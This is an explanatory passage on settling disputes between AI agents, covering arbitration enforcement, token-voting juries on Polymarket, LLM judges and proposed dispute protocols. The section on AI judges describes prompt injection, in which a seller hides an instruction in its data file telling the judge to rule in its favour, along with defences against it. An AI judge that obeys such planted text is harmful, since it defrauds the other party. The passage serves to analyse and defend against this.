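An arbitrator can't take money from a bank account. If the manufacturer ignores the award, the hospital has to bring the award and the arbitration agreement to a court in a country where the manufacturer has assets, most obviously Germany. Under the New York Convention, the court doesn't hear the case again, but it can refuse enforcement if, for example, there was no valid agreement, the loser had no proper notice, the arbitrator decided something the parties had not submitted, or the award violates the country's public policy. Otherwise the hospital can collect much as it would on a local judgment.

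A court cannot refuse to enforce an award because the arbitrator misjudged the evidence. This makes an award hard to escape, which helps a seller that expects to win, but a wrong award usually stands too.

The rule about notice could cause trouble for parties that use AI agents. If the hospital sent its complaint only to the manufacturer's sales agent after the manufacturer had shut that agent down, a court might find that the manufacturer never had a chance to defend itself. The terms should therefore name a contact that will outlast the agent, as the manufacturer's terms do in the scanner case.

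### Juries that reward agreement

UMA settles disputes for Polymarket, a website where people bet on real-world events. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750. The answer stands if nobody challenges it within a set period. A challenger must post an equal bond, and the question can then go to a vote of people who have staked UMA tokens. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that challengers dispute only about 1.5% of proposals and that a vote takes two to four days.

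Kleros draws a small jury at random for each case. People who have deposited more of its tokens are more likely to be selected.

Neither system can check who is right, so both reward jurors for voting with the majority and penalise the rest. For example, a juror might gain 10 by voting with the majority and lose 20 otherwise.

| The juror votes for | Most others vote for the truth | Most others vote for the lie |
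|---|---|---|
| **The truth** | 10 | −20 |
| **The lie** | −20 | 10 |
| **The lie, with a bribe** | 11 | 10 |

A juror who hasn't been bribed should vote for whichever answer the others are more likely to choose. The truth has an advantage because jurors can each find it on their own, whereas they would have to agree on a lie. Economists use the term "Schelling point" for an answer that people naturally converge on. But lying is also stable if everybody expects it, as it is under the rule that fines two parties for giving different reports. A juror who has studied difficult evidence may vote for the wrong answer because she expects the others to have read only the summary.

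The last row shows a bribe that Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, described in 2015. The briber promises 31 to each juror who votes for the lie and ends up in the minority. Such a juror gets 31 − 20 = 11, more than the 10 for voting honestly. If the lie wins, a juror who voted for it gets the usual 10, while one who voted honestly loses 20. So voting for the lie is better whatever the others do. If every juror reasons this way, the lie wins and the briber pays nothing.

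Jurors have to believe the promise of a bribe, and a smart contract can make it believable by holding the money. In the data sale, a buyer who wants its 75 back could lock up 93 to bribe a jury of three and expect to recover all of it. Kleros raises the amount the buyer must lock up by letting the loser appeal to a jury more than twice as large. The buyer would need 217 to bribe seven jurors and 465 to bribe fifteen. Appeals also cost the honest side money, so they protect a seller only if the sum in dispute is large enough.

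*SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, recommends secret ballots and larger panels on appeal. UMA's ballots are secret only until voting ends, according to DL News. That secrecy makes it harder for voters to copy each other, but a briber can still check afterwards who voted as agreed.

Someone with enough tokens can force a false ruling without bribing anybody. At UMA, an answer needs 65% of the votes. *SoK* found that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of them and the 13 largest more than 65%. UMA penalises only voters in the minority, so it would not penalise a group with 65% of the votes for a false ruling. As Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, the main deterrent is that a corrupt ruling might reduce the value of the token. Suppose a group holds tokens worth $6.5 million and wins $7 million in bets through a false ruling.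 If the tokens then lose a fifth of their value, the group is still $5.7 million ahead.

Liu and colleagues compared the sums at stake in 3,029 challenged Polymarket markets with the value of the tokens that UMA voters had staked at the time. Token voting was least secure in the markets with the most money at stake. In 24 markets, less than 1% of the total, a manipulator could have gained more than the value of the tokens needed to control the vote.

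### Disputed rulings on Polymarket

In March 2025, Polymarket traders were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April, in a market with a trading volume of about $7 million. No qualifying agreement existed when somebody proposed "Yes", and a challenge sent the question to UMA's voters, who let the answer stand. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, one large holder cast a substantial number of the "Yes" votes. News reports at the time put that holder's share at about a quarter, far short of 65%, so others must have voted the same way. *SoK* suggests that voters may do this because they are afraid to support the truth when they see large holders backing a different answer. Polymarket acknowledged that the result was not what its users had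 expected but refused to refund them.

The next controversy was about the meaning of "suit". *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes a market on whether President Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, which some traders called a suit and others did not. The market drew more than $200 million in trading. According to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*, the market first resolved to "Yes" on 1 July, but after a challenge UMA's voters decided on "No".

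Losing traders alleged manipulation, which UMA's co-founder denied. The ruling is easier to defend than the one on Ukraine, because UMA had decided in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. But when a question has no clear answer, jurors who want the reward for voting with the majority have to guess which reading the largest holders will prefer.

Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* reports a *Wall Street Journal* analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one in five disputes, at least one voter had money on the outcome. A judge or arbitrator with such an interest would have to withdraw. The ten largest wallets also held more than half of the voting power in most disputes.

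Larger disputes followed in 2026. In June, the outcome of a $345 million market depended on whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran counted as a "permanent" end to hostilities, as Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*. Over the previous three years, nine wallets had cast about half of all UMA votes on Polymarket questions, according to Outlook Money's *How nine crypto wallets influence billion dollar Polymarket disputes*.

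Some losing traders have gone to court. Liu and colleagues mention a lawsuit over whether to count a bitcoin sale that the seller made before the market's deadline but disclosed afterwards. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation. A payout after a token vote, like other automatic payments, doesn't stop the losers from suing a company they can identify.

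Polymarket has changed who may propose answers but not who votes on disputes. Since August 2025, it has accepted proposals only from approved accounts, under a system called the Managed Optimistic Oracle. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) found that one account made 66% of the proposals in September 2025 and 45% in November. The first proposal matched the final result more than 99.7% of the time, but this match is partly automatic, because a proposal that nobody challenges becomes the final result.

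Liu and colleagues propose adding a second stage. Anyone who thought a vote was wrong could post a bond and ask a trusted reviewer to examine it, and voters who had supported a false answer would lose their stake. Voters would also receive a fee for their research. In simulations where checking the facts cost a voter $4 on average, fees of up to about $480 were enough for 99% of the markets that had sufficient stake behind them. A single forfeited $750 bond would cover that amount. But traders would have to trust the reviewer, much as they would trust a court.

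A token vote would help two companies' agents less than it helps gamblers. The thousands of strangers who vote can look up whether Ukraine signed a deal, but they can't easily find out whether a private data set suits one buyer's business.

### AI judges

An AI judge could make disputes over very small sums worth deciding. Liu and colleagues cite tests in which AI agents completed web-search tasks for 20 cents or less each.

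In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. The system analyses the claims and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing an award. The review adds time and cost, but it helps protect the award from legal challenge. French domestic arbitration law, for example, allows only natural persons to serve as arbitrators. The Legal Context Protocol's *Reference Implementation* contrasts an arbitration award, which courts recognise, with "algorithmic dispute resolution". If a model rules alone, the parties can let a program move escrowed money according to the ruling, but they can't assume that a foreign court will treat it as an award.

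Wen and colleagues tested whether models could reproduce the outcomes of 259 disputed Polymarket markets. They gave each model Polymarket's rules and told it to search only for information from before the decision. Each model judged every case three times, and they took its majority answer as its verdict.

| | Matched the final result | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek V3.1** | 89.6% | 87.6% |
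| **Qwen Max** | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| **GPT-4o** | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| **GPT-4o Search Preview** | 71.4% | 86.1% |

These results measure agreement with the official outcomes, which may be wrong. A model that had approved the Ukraine ruling would have been marked correct. Many of the cases may also have been easy, since Liu and colleagues found that more than half of the challenges they observed concerned answers proposed too early. Some of the 259 may never have gone to a vote, since Wen and colleagues report that in a typical disputed market, a challenge is followed by a second proposal that nobody contests. However, newer models would probably do better.

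Taken at face value, the best score is just short of the 90% accuracy that the data sale requires when there is no deposit. But a data set's quality may be easier or harder to judge than the questions on Polymarket.

A consistent judge can still be a poor one. In the last row, GPT-4o Search Preview gave the same answer when asked again much more reliably than GPT-4o, but it matched fewer results. Consistent mistakes can be worse than random ones, because a seller that discovers a consistent mistake can exploit it in every contract that names the same judge.

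Language models that grade text can also favour longer answers, the answer they read first, or writing that resembles their own. The parties can test for an order bias by having the model judge the case again with the submissions reversed. Removing a preference for longer answers is harder, since a longer submission may contain more evidence.

Deliberate manipulation is a greater danger, because the parties supply most of what the judge reads. A seller could hide a sentence in its data file telling the judge to rule in the seller's favour. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for AI agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Those attempts targeted ordinary agents, but a party to a lawsuit would have a stronger motive to manipulate a judge. Reid and colleagues recommend filtering out hidden text and having a separate model, with no power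 to act, paraphrase untrusted material. But paraphrasing is risky in a contract dispute, because the case may depend on the exact words.

### When judge and party run on the same model

The buyer's agent, the seller's agent and the judge may all run on one company's model. Reid and colleagues expect organisations to rely on the same few commercial providers, and an organisation can't see which model the other side uses unless their agreement requires disclosure.

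If the judge and the seller's agent share a model, they may misread a clause in the same way. The seller would then deliver the wrong thing in good faith, and the judge would approve it. Any preference the judge has for writing like its own would also help the seller if the buyer's agent ran on a different model.

If the contract fixes the judge's model and prompt in advance, as Ciliberto and colleagues propose for their expert, a seller that can run the same model could also privately test many versions of its submission and send the most persuasive one. A buyer with equal access could do the same, so the advantage goes to whoever spends more on testing.

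A panel of judges doesn't help if its members make the same mistakes. Three independent judges who are each wrong 10% of the time reach a wrong majority 2.8% of the time, but three copies of one model may still be wrong almost 10% of the time. In the Polymarket test, Qwen Max gave the same answer all three times in 96% of cases, so the second and third answers rarely added anything.

After a dispute begins, the parties could draw the judge at random from models made by different companies. Rehearsing a case in advance would then take more work, and the models would be less likely to share the same errors. Rulings would also be harder to predict, which is a loss because two agents that can both predict the ruling have no reason to pay for one.

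### Naming the adjudicator in advance

Once a dispute has begun, each side will prefer whichever adjudicator is likely to favour it. Reid and colleagues therefore advise organisations to name arbitrators, standards of evidence and cancellation periods in advance for high-value commitments. Without an agreed procedure, each principal may insist that its own agent acted correctly. The Legal Context Protocol lets the terms include a separate hash of the arbitration clause.

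*Agentic Dispute Protocol* (Kotecha, 2025) proposes a common format for the whole dispute procedure. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Publication as a draft doesn't imply IETF approval, and this version expired on 17 April 2026. Kotecha's company, Consulate, runs a dispute service based on the protocol.

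In the draft's example, a customer's contract promises responses within 200 milliseconds, and one agent claims $5,000 because the service was slower. The procedure has five main steps:

1. The claimant files a signed claim that identifies the contract and the agreed method, here a decision by experts.
2. The other side admits or denies each part of the claim and may make a counterclaim.
3. Both submit evidence such as server logs, each item with a hash, a timestamp and a signature.
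4. A panel of two AI models and one human decides.
5. The service issues the decision as a file for software and a document for people, and a smart contract can make the payment.

Hashes link the entries in the case log, as in a blockchain, but they can't show whether a server log was accurate to begin with.

The draft also describes a public list of adjudicators with the results of their bias audits. One sample entry gives an AI arbitrator a "fairness score" of 0.91 but doesn't define the score. Kotecha leaves the rules of procedure, the AI models' methods, the fees and the means of enforcement to others. Two services could both follow the protocol and reach opposite decisions on the same evidence, so the parties must name a service and its rules in their contract, as well as the protocol.

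*ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a newer and more detailed draft, requires each principal to sign an "arbitration mandate" before its agent starts trading. The mandate identifies the pool of arbitrators, the governing law and the fees. A later version of the mandate can't apply to deals already under way.

| | Deals up to $1,000 | Larger deals |
|---|---|---|
| **Panel** | AI models | People |
| **Time to dispute the deal** | 72 hours | 14 days |
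| **Filing fee** | 10% of the value, from $1 to $100 | 10% of the value, from $50 to $1,000 |
| **Target time for a ruling** | 4 hours | 24 hours |
| **Time to appeal** | 12 hours | 48 hours |

If the data cost $75, filing a claim would cost $7.50, and the winner would get that fee back. Many small claims would be worth filing at that price, but not a claim for a tenth of a cent.

Stone's company, SwarmSync.AI, would choose the pool of arbitrators, and a verifiable random draw would select each panel from it. Neither party could pick a friendly arbitrator, but both would have to trust SwarmSync. Only principals could file claims. An agent that noticed a problem could alert its principal, but the alert would lapse if nobody responded in time. If a panel misses its deadline, Stone recommends holding the money and appointing another panel. An automatic refund would give a dishonest buyer a reason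 to disrupt the first panel.

A good procedure can't make up for vague terms. Stone cites a figure from Kleros that about 40% of cases are about an ambiguous specification rather than whether somebody acted. Reid and colleagues suggest that organisations agree on definitions of words such as "delivery" before their agents use them. Naming a source of evidence also helps, but it may not prevent a dispute. One Polymarket contract relies on the analytics firm Arkham to identify the wallets of Satoshi Nakamoto, bitcoin's anonymous inventor. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reports that challengers still contested two "Yes" answers about activity in those wallets, and that the question was in final review in early December 2026.

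### Cancellation periods

Some disputes would never arise if a person could cancel an agent's mistake in time. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then realises it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its limit only when the negotiation began, so it closes a deal above $10,000. A cooling-off period would let the buyer withdraw without asking anyone to rule on whether the agent had authority to make the deal.

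During that period, however, the buyer is not bound. Suppose the buyer in the data sale may cancel within 24 hours. If the seller starts work at once and spends its 60, the buyer can threaten to cancel unless the price falls to 50. The seller should therefore wait a day before starting, which delays delivery. Even then, the buyer can spend the day looking for a better offer. If it finds equivalent data for 70, it will cancel to save 5, and the seller will lose an expected profit of 15.

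A cancellation fee of 15 would solve this. The buyer would no longer cancel to save 5, but it would pay 15 to get out of a deal in which its agent had agreed to 7,500 instead of 75. The seller would be no worse off than if the sale at 75 had gone ahead, provided it had not started work.

Reid and colleagues note that such remedies work only as fast as people can act. If a purchase has to take effect within seconds, nobody has time to review it, and the principal must rely on the spending limit it set beforehand.
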